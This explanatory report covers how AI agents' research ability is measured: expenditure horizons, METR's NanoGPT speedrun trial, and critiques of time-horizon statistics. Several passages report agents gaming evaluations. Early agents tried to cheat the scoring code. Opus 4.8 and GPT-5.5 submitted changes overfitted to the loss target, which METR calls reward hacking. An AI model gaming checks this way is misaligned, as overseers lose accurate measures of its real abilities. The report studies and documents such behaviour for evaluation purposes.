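Suppose a new agent scores x/20 with a budget of x dollars on the task from the example, so that a point costs $20 with the agent and $100 with the person. The two curves never cross, so the agent does at least as well as the person however large the budget, and its expenditure horizon is infinite. The largest saving is also infinite, because every further dollar spent on the agent saves another $4. An even better agent would have the same infinite values, so we couldn't tell the two agents apart by either measure.

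The relative cost still works. It is 5 at every score for this agent and would be 10 for an agent that needed only $10 per point. Evaluators can also calculate the continuous time horizon as long as people can reach the agent's scores. Above the highest human score, all comparisons with human expenditure fail, and evaluators have to return to measures that use only the agent's curve. METR suggests describing the agent's returns the way economists describe human research, for example as the cost of each 1% improvement.

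In the apple-picking model, an agent that works faster than a person is ahead at every budget once λ reaches 1 and it can reach every apple. METR notes that if agents were ahead at every budget throughout the research that improves leading AI systems, many definitions would count that research as automated. Losing the expenditure horizon as a measure would then be an important finding. But the agents' lead would have to hold across a broad set of problems, and evaluators would have to test large enough budgets, because an agent that leads at every budget up to $10,000 may still fall behind at $50,000.

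### When people and agents work together

Most users do not choose between an agent and a person, so evaluators may want a third curve for a person working with an agent. In the simplest version, which follows from the saving calculation, the agent spends the first $2,500 to reach 50 points, and a person continues at $100 a point. With $10,000, this team scores 125 points, while the agent and the person would each score 100 alone.

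Beyond $2,500, the team's curve runs parallel to the person's and 25 points above it. The team is therefore ahead at every budget, and its expenditure horizon is infinite, although its advantage is modest. The saving remains $2,500 at any higher score, but the relative cost falls from 2 at a score of 50 to 1.25 at a score of 125 because the saving becomes a smaller share of the total cost.

Real collaboration involves more than one handover. A person can suggest an approach, stop the agent when it is wasting money and use part of its work. The team would do at least as well as the person or the agent alone if people always chose well when to use the agent, but they don't. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI tools.

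A trial with a human-only comparison group has since become difficult to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers declined to join METR's follow-up study because they did not want to work without AI. Developers who gain most from AI were presumably the most likely to decline, and the researchers think their absence made the measured benefit too small. Lower pay also affected who took part. When developers ran several agents at once, the researchers could no longer reliably measure how long each task took.

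One alternative is to compare how long two groups using different models take to reach the same result. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same language-model training script. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which makes it 1.8 times as fast.

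This is a relative cost at a fixed score, measured in human hours, with users of the older model as the baseline instead of people working alone. Nobody has to give up AI to take part, and the method would still work if both groups far outperformed unaided people. It does not show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. It also leaves out any difference in what the two models cost to run, because it counts only human hours. The figure of 1.8 comes from a pilot on one task, so the method is more widely useful than the figure.

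### Matching the measure to the purpose

An evaluator who has recorded both score curves can calculate all ten measures, so they don't have to choose one in advance. The best measure for a headline figure depends on the decision it should inform.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare agents under a common limit | Score at fixed expenditure | The limit, and whether scores were still rising |
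| Compare agents whose scores have levelled off | Score at the plateau | The rule for calling a curve level |
| Track how fast an existing ability gets cheaper | Expenditure at fixed score | The target score and the date of the prices |
| Decide whether a larger budget is worthwhile | Returns to expenditure | The range of budgets tested |
| Choose an agent for work with a known value | Score net of cost | The value of a point |
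| Follow progress on tasks with only right and wrong answers | Binary time horizon | The agent's budget |
| Follow progress on graded tasks | Continuous time horizon | The agent's budget and the range of the human curve |
| Find the budget at which people overtake agents | Expenditure horizon | The starting point, including earlier work by agents |
| Decide when people should take over from an agent | Expenditure saving | The agent's expenditure at the switch |
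| Compare agents or teams that beat people at every budget | Relative cost at fixed score | The score, and which costs the ratio includes |

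## What did the expenditure horizon show on a real problem?

In July 2026, METR estimated expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in training a small language model quickly. The two best agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had horizons of about $3,300 and $2,300. Above those budgets, a person would have improved the contest's code more for the same money. Both figures depend heavily on how much it costs people to make an improvement.

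### The contest

Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can on eight H100 GPUs. Loss measures how badly the model predicts unfamiliar text. The rules fix the hardware, the text and the target, but contestants may change the model's design, the training schedule and the GPU code. They build on the current record, whose code is public.

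Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 90 seconds. The contest suits an expenditure horizon because progress has been fairly steady and new results are cheap to check. It also resembles real AI research on a tiny scale. According to METR's history of the contest, the developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, adopted Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun.

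Gains are now so small that ordinary variation between machines can hide them. One contributor re-ran the 86.10-second record and got 86.74 seconds, then reduced that time to 86.22. The maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second gain from the existing record, so the official record became 85.58 seconds.

### What a 1% improvement costs a person

METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records between them, and asked how long six of these had taken.

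| Record | Speed-up | Hours reported | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. For record 58, the contributor spent about three days trying roughly 30 ideas, one of which worked. Record 43, however, was a one-line change that worked after about two attempts.

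For the other records, METR had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code changes, discussions and timing logs and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, including dead ends. The estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1%. They were too low for the six records from the interviews, totaling about 90 hours compared with the 142 reported. For record 46, the model estimated about seven hours, but the contributor had spent 40, mostly on reading and experiments that led to a small code change.

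METR therefore multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58, the ratio of the two totals. This gives about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The correction is based on six records by two people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. That uncertainty alone means a 1% improvement could cost anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900.

With the correction, all the work on the contest comes to about 1,650 hours, or $250,000. Roughly $50,000 went into the records before number 19, when contributors could still borrow well-known techniques and each 1% cut in training time cost about $200. The remaining $200,000 paid for a 57% cut, which equals 84 successive cuts of 1% (ln 0.43 / ln 0.99) at about $2,400 each.

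In the later period, the cost of a 1% gain hardly changed while the training speed doubled. METR compares this with a standard model of research,

Ȧ/A = R·A^(−β)

where A is the speed, Ȧ/A is its growth rate, R is the research effort, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises. If doubling A leaves the cost of a 1% gain unchanged, 2^β is about 1 and β is about zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The contributors' explanation was that their tools and intuition improved while good ideas became harder to find.

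The language model's estimates also imply that an original idea takes about eight times as much work per 1% as a borrowed one. This is weak evidence, because the instructions told the model to allow more time for original ideas.

### Five days and $10,000 per agent

METR ran six models as agents, each starting from record 78, which was set in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and GPU time. It had 32 H100 GPUs and could run several experiments at once. The scaffold prompted it to continue until it reached a large token limit. Agents could score their work as often as they liked, and were instructed to test ideas in a few runs and confirm the promising ones in eight.

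Agents had tried to cheat on early versions of the task, so METR moved the timing and scoring code into files the agents could not edit. This code checked that the model began untrained and calculated the loss from the model's predictions. An agent could no longer submit a model trained in advance or report a false time or loss.

The agents had the GPUs continuously and probably ran more experiments than they needed, at 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

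An agent that tries hundreds of small changes and keeps the fastest will keep some that only looked faster by chance. METR therefore re-ran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which left both with a horizon of zero. The other four agents had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

GPT-5.5's final code was about 1% faster than the starting code, and Opus 4.8's was about 1.5% faster. Each gain was roughly one second, similar to the gain from one or two human contributions. At $2,500 per 1%, people would have achieved these gains for about $2,500 and $3,750, far less than the $10,000 cost of a full run.

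METR concluded that agents working alone had so far barely affected progress in the contest, since their horizons were tiny compared with the $250,000 of human work. But that total covers two years of work by dozens of people, so a single five-day run was bound to look small. The $3,300 figure is easier to interpret as the price of 22 hours of human work.

The trial also left out people working with agents, which is perhaps its biggest limitation, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's contribution to research. Agents can have a short horizon when working alone and still have a large effect on research as a whole.

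### What the maintainer would accept

The contest's maintainer reviewed five changes by each of the two best agents.

| Verdict | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good optimisation | 1 | 2 |
| Mergeable, but less general | 2 | 2 |
| Reject | 2 | 1 |

Opus 4.8's best change was to give a larger share of the training steps to the last stage, which uses longer texts. The model being trained then reached the target about 60 steps earlier. GPT-5.5 timed the stages of training and rewrote the code that feeds text to the GPUs. The maintainer called this change the "coolest one" of the batch.

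Two of the rejected changes were too closely fitted to the target. Opus 4.8 let training run past the end of its schedule and stopped it as soon as the loss reached the target of 3.28. GPT-5.5 froze part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. METR regards such changes as a form of reward hacking, although the maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable. The other rejected change had no effect on speed.

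The maintainer would merge seven of the ten changes, but these account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only this share leaves gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%. At $2,500 per 1%, the horizons would then be at most about $2,250 and $1,250.

Much of the agents' work was adjusting settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, most of them different combinations of a few numbers. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for training other models. This fits the apple-picking model, in which agents run out of easy improvements. Human contributors may be approaching the same problem, because large improvements have become harder to find.

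### How the horizon changes with the human cost

METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher cost of human progress. Dividing each horizon by the cost of a 1% speed-up by humans gives the percentage speed-up the agent had reached at that budget.

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8's horizon | Speed-up there | GPT-5.5's horizon | Speed-up there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
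| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

The ranking changes at $1,000 per 1%, where GPT-5.5 moves ahead. METR describes the order as roughly preserved, which is fair because the reversal depends on a difference of 0.04 percentage points in speed-up. The size of the horizons is much less stable than their order, since multiplying the human cost by 2.5 makes Opus 4.8's horizon about 27 times as long.

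The jump occurs because Opus 4.8 achieved most of its speed-up between $120 and $3,300, and gained little after that. If a 1% speed-up costs a person $1,000, the person overtakes the agent before it has made most of that progress. If it costs $2,500, the person doesn't overtake the agent until its progress has almost stopped. As the human cost rises further, the agent's horizon grows roughly in proportion.

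The $14,400 figure is also above the $10,000 spending limit. It is the cost of the human work needed to match the agent's result, and it assumes that the agent would have found nothing more with more money. If the agent had found more, the horizon would be longer.

### An inefficient set-up and hidden human work

METR thinks a more efficient scaffold would lower the agents' costs without changing their horizons dramatically. This is right for Opus 4.8 at $2,500 of human work per 1% speed-up. Its final speed-up of 1.5% is worth only $3,750 at that rate, so its horizon could not exceed that amount unless it also found better ideas. At $1,000 per 1%, efficiency matters a great deal. If the same run had cost 60% less, Opus 4.8 would have reached a 1.32% speed-up for $1,320, and its horizon would have been at least that much instead of $120. A saving of that size seems possible when experiments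 make up most of the cost.

The estimate for humans leaves out a lot of thinking. One contributor reported about 500 hours of general thinking and conversation about the contest over a year. That adds about 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records, more than the six records' average of 24 hours. The estimate also omits the research behind borrowed ideas and the work of people who never set a record. Counting these would raise the cost of human progress and lengthen the agents' horizons.

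Leaving out people's computing costs matters much less. The same contributor spent about $3,000 on GPUs for all 18 records, or about $170 per record, compared with $3,600 for 24 hours of work.

### What the agents may already have known

METR first tried starting agents from record 12, set in November 2024, but had to discard the results because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and then used ideas from later records. As far as METR could tell, the final trial avoided this problem. When asked, none of the models showed any knowledge of records after number 78, not even Opus 4.8, whose training data extended to May 2026.

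OpenAI and Anthropic may still have trained their models on the contest itself, and neither has disclosed whether it did. It is unclear which way such training would bias the result. In one passage METR expects it to make the horizon too short, and in another to overstate what agents can achieve. Both could happen if an agent quickly repeated familiar improvements and then had nothing left to try.

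The starting code also contained earlier work by agents, which probably made the horizons shorter. Four records up to that point credit both an AI system and a person. For one of them, the Station system found that the compiled code had ignored a setting for months, which people had missed. METR's history of the contest rates none of the four contributions as deep, but recent human contributions were often similar.

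### One run of each model

METR ran each model once. Its error bands reflect noise in the measured training times, but not the chance that the same model would pursue better or worse ideas on another attempt.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, gives an idea of how large that variation can be. The company made 153 runs with 18 models on a related contest, which counts the training steps, rather than the seconds, needed to reach the target. Two runs of the same model in the same scaffold typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. The best runs of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were also 54 steps apart at that point, so the $1,000 gap between their expenditure horizons could easily be due to chance.

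METR would ideally repeat the measurement on several hard problems. The CIFAR speedrun, used in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, is another possible test. Its goal is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one GPU as fast as possible. Measuring an expenditure horizon there would require a separate estimate of what human progress costs.

### Evidence from newer models

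Prime Intellect tested Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were not in the trial, on the step-counting contest. Each run had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
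| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

The final results come from runs of different lengths, but Fable 5 was already well ahead of Opus 4.8 after 24 hours. Prime Intellect found that most models had similar ideas and that the best models tested them more carefully. These models repeated experiments with borderline results, returned to rejected ideas after changing the code, and removed changes that no longer helped. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

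These results do not give an expenditure horizon, because Prime Intellect did not estimate what the human progress had cost. An earlier experiment shows why that cost matters. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps in May, beating the human baseline of 2,990. But Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 together used about 14,000 hours of H200 time, which would cost about $42,000 at $3 an hour. A person might have achieved more with the same money.

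In the original contest, an automated system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June, according to a post by Yiping Wang listed on Backlist. This 3% improvement was twice what Opus 4.8 achieved in METR's trial, and Recursive's system started from faster code. By METR's central estimate, the same gain would cost about $7,500 in human work, so the system was cheaper than a person only if all its runs, including the failures, cost less than that.

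## How accurate are the human times and the fitted horizons?

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is much more reliable than its figure for any one agent. Errors in the human times, the shape of the fitted curve and the choice of tasks can each change a recent agent's horizon by a third or more. Most of these errors affect old and new agents similarly, so they have little effect on the doubling time.

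### Few timings, especially for long tasks

METR typically has about four human attempts at each of its 228 tasks, and it uses only the successful ones. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, report that 29% of the human times are experts' estimates, because METR had no usable timings. Timings are rarest among the long tasks that now determine the best agents' horizons. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

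In March 2026, METR estimated the noise in human times by comparing different people's times on the same task. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, which the analysis approximated with the average time. Experts' estimates were slightly worse, with 80% within a factor of four. With this much noise in individual times, the average of two successful attempts would be within a factor of two of the true length 80% of the time, and the average of four within a factor of 1.7.

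### Which way the errors push

Someone who gives up on a task after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish it. METR leaves out failed attempts like this, which makes its human times, and therefore its horizons, too short. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis counted failed attempts, which raised horizons by 28–47%. The right correction depends on why people failed.

Differences in skill mostly have the opposite effect. Thomas Kwa, in his list of limitations for METR, points out that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR paid. Familiarity with the code matters even more. METR once gave its paid participants some tasks from the maintenance of its own code, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that METR's engineers had done them about ten times as fast. On work like that, a ten-hour horizon measured against the paid participants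 would be about a one-hour horizon measured against the people who normally do the job.

| Source of error | Recorded human times | Resulting horizons |
|---|---|---|
| METR drops failed attempts | Too short | Too short |
| Participants are less skilled than top engineers | Too long by the standard of top engineers | Too long by that standard |
| Participants don't know the code | Too long by the standard of people who do | Too long by that standard |
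| Bonuses reward speed | Shorter than at an ordinary working pace | Shorter |
| Stronger participants may take the harder tasks | Too short for long tasks | Too short for the best agents |
| Random noise | Too long for the longest tasks | 50% horizons too long for the best agents, 80% horizons too short |

Noise in the recorded human times distorts the times for the longest tasks, even if it averages out over the whole suite. A task recorded at 20 hours might be a 10-hour task done by a slow person or a 40-hour task done by a fast one. The suite has many more tasks of around 10 hours than of around 40, so the recorded time is more likely to be an overestimate.

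METR tried to measure this effect with a technique called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The analyst adds further noise to the human times, refits the horizon and fits a trend to the results:

horizon with added noise / published horizon = e^(cλ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise, where λ = 1 means adding as much noise as the data already contain, and c is estimated from the simulations. Setting λ to −1 extrapolates back to data without noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this correction cut the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The size of the correction is very uncertain, and METR cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60% for the best agents. For agents before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to the 50% horizon. METR also tried capping task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by 10–15%.

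The corrections for noise and for failed attempts change the estimate in opposite directions. Multiplying them would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 10 to 11 hours, close to the published figure, though the two corrections may well interact. A reader who applies only one of them could get a less accurate estimate than the published one.

### Why the doubling time hardly changes

METR treats each human time as exact. In the reanalysis posted on LessWrong in November 2026, ErnestScribbler treated the times as uncertain and recalculated the horizons and the trend. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3, up or down, when all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

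The trend is so stable because it depends on the ratios between agents' horizons. If every human time is too long by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too long by the same factor, and the ratios don't change. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up by 1.2 doublings but keeps the same slope. With a doubling time of seven months, agents would reach any given horizon about eight months later than the chart suggests.

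Errors that grow with task length change the slope, but not by much over several years. The horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If the times for short tasks are accurate but the long tasks really take half as long as METR estimates, there were 6.5 doublings, or one every 5.4 months.

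The same error matters much more over a single year. If horizons seem to double three times in a year but really double only twice, the doubling time is six months, not four. Kwa credits this worry to Tom Cunningham, also of METR, who pointed out that errors in the unmeasured long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler describes a related bias that can't be confirmed or ruled out from the public data. If METR's stronger participants tended to take the harder tasks, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

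### The 14 tasks behind the 2025 figures

In 2025, the best agents had horizons of between one and four hours, but METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by LessWrong user shash42, argued that people were basing investment decisions and forecasts on far too few tasks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours but had a horizon of only 59 minutes. It failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that the model may have failed more because of the subject than the length, since AI companies were cautious about training models in cybersecurity.

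The post also argues that companies could easily raise their models' horizons, even without meaning to. METR had published the topics of the tasks, and many were in cybersecurity and machine learning, where companies were already working to improve their models. In his list for METR, Kwa says more generally that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do to avoid overestimating their models.

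In March 2026, METR recalculated horizons using only the roughly 85% of its tasks that are private. Most 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, some up and some down, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from excluding a handful of public RE-Bench tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0–50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR considers the results legitimate because Opus 4.6 does well on optimisation tasks in general.

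Two checks in the comments weakened another of the post's claims, that METR's formula produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee fitted a deliberately crude curve and still got an exponential trend. Another commenter estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length, without assuming any overall curve, and got a similar trend with wider intervals. The post's author then accepted that the choice of curve probably did not matter. According to the METR employee, the trend comes from the data, because task lengths are spread over a logarithmic scale and agents' raw scores have risen at a steady rate.

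The criticism of the small sample was right, and METR has since added tasks. The new suite reduced the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But agents can now do longer tasks, and METR again has too little data at those lengths. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take that estimate literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but she still concluded that her forecasts for the year had been much too low.

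### METR's tests of its own assumptions

METR's March 2026 analysis also replaced the fitted curve with about a dozen alternatives. One capped an agent's chance of success at 99.5%, however easy the task, because people also make mistakes on trivial work. Some gave less weight to surprising failures, and others followed the observed success rates without a formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon.

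| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on recent 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| A different success curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Private tasks only | Usually 5–10% up or down; Opus 4.6 down 40% | Mostly down |
| Correction for noisy human times | Down by perhaps 30% (range 0–60%) | Up by perhaps 20% (range 0–50%) |
| No task counted as longer than eight hours | Down by 10–15% | Little change |

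Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon, so on these grounds METR's published figures for recent agents are more likely too high than too low. Nearly all the results stay within the published confidence intervals, which reflect the choice of tasks. METR considers that choice the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction, so small differences between agents mean very little. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

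### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, makes the much stronger claim that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. METR's own tests changed them by at most a factor of two. Kwa does not strongly defend the 80% figures and calls them "kind of an afterthought". He would prefer that anyone with enough tasks fit a more flexible curve.

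Two estimates of an agent's 80% horizon can differ tenfold just because they define it differently. It can mean the task length at which the agent succeeds on 80% of runs averaged over all tasks, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of typical difficulty. Suppose an agent always succeeds on tasks up to a certain difficulty and always fails on harder ones, and that tasks of typical difficulty reach this limit when they are two hours long. Under the second definition, its 50% and 80% horizons are both two hours.

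But some tasks are much harder for an agent than others of the same length. If this spread in difficulty has a standard deviation of two doublings of human time, average success drops to 80% at 37-minute tasks. If the standard deviation is four doublings, it drops to 80% at 12-minute tasks. The 50% horizon stays at two hours under either definition. METR fits its curve to all tasks together, so its figure is an average over tasks. That definition is more useful to someone who is about to give the agent a new task and doesn't know whether it is one of the hard ones.

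### Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 AI models. Their simpler model replaces the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve:

logit p = a − b f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, a is the agent's ability and t is the human time. The function f converts human time into difficulty. It can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it never falls. All agents share f and the slope b, so the shape of f describes the tasks rather than any one agent.

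Their fuller model gives every task its own difficulty, θ, which the computer estimates from the results of all the agents:

logit p = a − bθ

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The last two terms allow a task, or a whole family of similar tasks, to be harder or easier than its human time suggests.

The difficulty curve was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an agent than one that takes a few minutes. An agent needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

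Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the flat stretch was a result of overfitting. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. They compared these predictions with those from the version of METR's curve in which all agents share a slope. Both new models did better on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. The new estimates for some of these agents fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. The old and new curves almost coincide for the strongest agents, so the finding changes the earlier horizon estimates more than the latest ones.

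### Two plots for checking a time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two plots with any set of time horizons. One of them, the time-to-difficulty plot, shows each task as a point, with its human time on the horizontal axis and its estimated difficulty for agents on the vertical axis. The curve f runs through the points. If the curve is steep compared with the scatter around it, human time is a good guide to difficulty. The plot also includes a reference line on which difficulty rises by 0.71 standard deviations for each standard deviation of log human time. At that slope, human time explains about half of the variation in difficulty (0.71² ≈ 0.5). METR's tasks do well by this standard overall, but those that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes do not.

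The other plot shows progress over time without using horizons. It plots models' chance of success against their release dates, with a separate series for tasks of 15 seconds, 1 minute, 4 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. Where two series are far apart, agents are much less likely to succeed at the longer tasks. The series for 4 and 15 minutes are close together, so an agent with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed at tasks of any length than one with a 4-minute horizon.

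These plots test only how human time relates to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work and that METR measured the human times well. They also warn that the curve could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. A straight-line fit would not show this.

### Repeated runs agree too often

GPT-5 always passed some tasks near its time horizon and always failed others, and Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. Using METR's curve and assuming that runs were independent, they predicted that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

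Extra runs on the same task therefore add less information than they seem to. If the results of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, six runs are worth only 1.7. An evaluator who wants a more precise horizon should spend the money on new tasks instead, although these also need human times. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model includes this correlation and gives less weight to tasks with many runs. METR partly allows for it by resampling whole tasks when it calculates confidence intervals.

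### People's own success rate as a yardstick

People also fail more often on longer tasks, so it isn't obvious that an agent should need a 50% success rate to count as equal to a person. On METR's fitted curve, people succeed at only 22% of 16-hour tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore uses the task length at which an agent's success curve meets the human one. By this measure, GPT-5 was more reliable than people on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, twice its 50% horizon.

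METR again objects that its pay scheme encouraged people to give up early. The post acknowledges that the data are weak and tests what would happen if people really succeeded at half of all 16-hour tasks. The table shows the two human curves and the Opus 4.5 curve, all calculated from the post's slopes.

| Human time | People in METR's data | People, if 50% succeed at 16 hours | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
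| 15 minutes | 74% | 82% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 73% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 62% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 50% | 33% |

With METR's data, Opus 4.5 is ahead of people at every length in the table, and the curves cross only at 444 billion minutes. With the stronger human curve, they cross at 36 minutes. The crossing point is useless as a measure until there is better data on how often people succeed. The idea behind it is sound, though, and evaluators could publish the human and agent success rates for each task length they have tested. The post estimates that agents would overtake people at every task length by September 2026 using METR's data, and by December 2026 using the stronger curve. These dates are closer together than the crossing points, but they extrapolate a steeply rising curve fitted to very few models.

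### Does doubling the horizon mean doubling the ability?

Lewis argues that a doubled value on any measure of AI capability does not mean doubled ability, even for time horizons, which have a true zero and a natural unit. A person who gets six questions right on a mathematics test is probably better at the subject than one who gets four, but not 50% better. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as one from 20 to 30, but nobody has shown that equal steps in a benchmark score, a chess-style rating or a time horizon are equal steps in ability.

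Lewis points to the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, whose horizons were 293 and 719 minutes. If each minute represented the same amount of ability, this one update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. But each doubling of the horizon corresponds to an increase of only about six percentage points in the share of METR's tasks that agents complete, which makes the update worth about eight points.

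Lewis suggests that horizons grow exponentially partly because the time a person needs seems to rise exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Steady improvement in an agent's ability would then produce exponential growth in horizons, and the same progress would look linear on a log scale.

Nguyen and Fithian's results fit this reading. Their models estimate each agent's ability, a, separately from its horizon. After rescaling, these abilities match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates do. METR's chart therefore closely tracks a general ability to do these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. But this ability is measured by success on METR's tasks, which doesn't establish how useful the agents are. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, someone who helped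 build METR's benchmark guessed that doubling the horizon might speed up work on much longer tasks by a factor of only about 1.2.

Lewis also thinks the faster growth since 2024 could partly be an artefact. Agents' scores began to rise faster at about the time they had mastered the very short SWAA tasks and moved on to HCAST. If HCAST tasks separate strong agents from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would look like acceleration at that point. Some evidence counts against a large effect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, left out the SWAA tasks and found that the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019 to 2025. The move to HCAST also cannot explain rapid growth among later agents, which had all mastered SWAA already.

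### Extending the trend

Moss fitted four reasonable models to METR's data and found that they described the existing results equally well but differed widely in their forecasts. Kwa gives an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model assumes that horizons will grow faster than exponentially. Changing one poorly known number in that model, which sets how much faster they grow, moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

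It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but METR's tasks are all self-contained, and none involves a continuing exchange with a person. Its data therefore can't show whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace somebody who gets regular feedback from a manager or could do the whole job alone.

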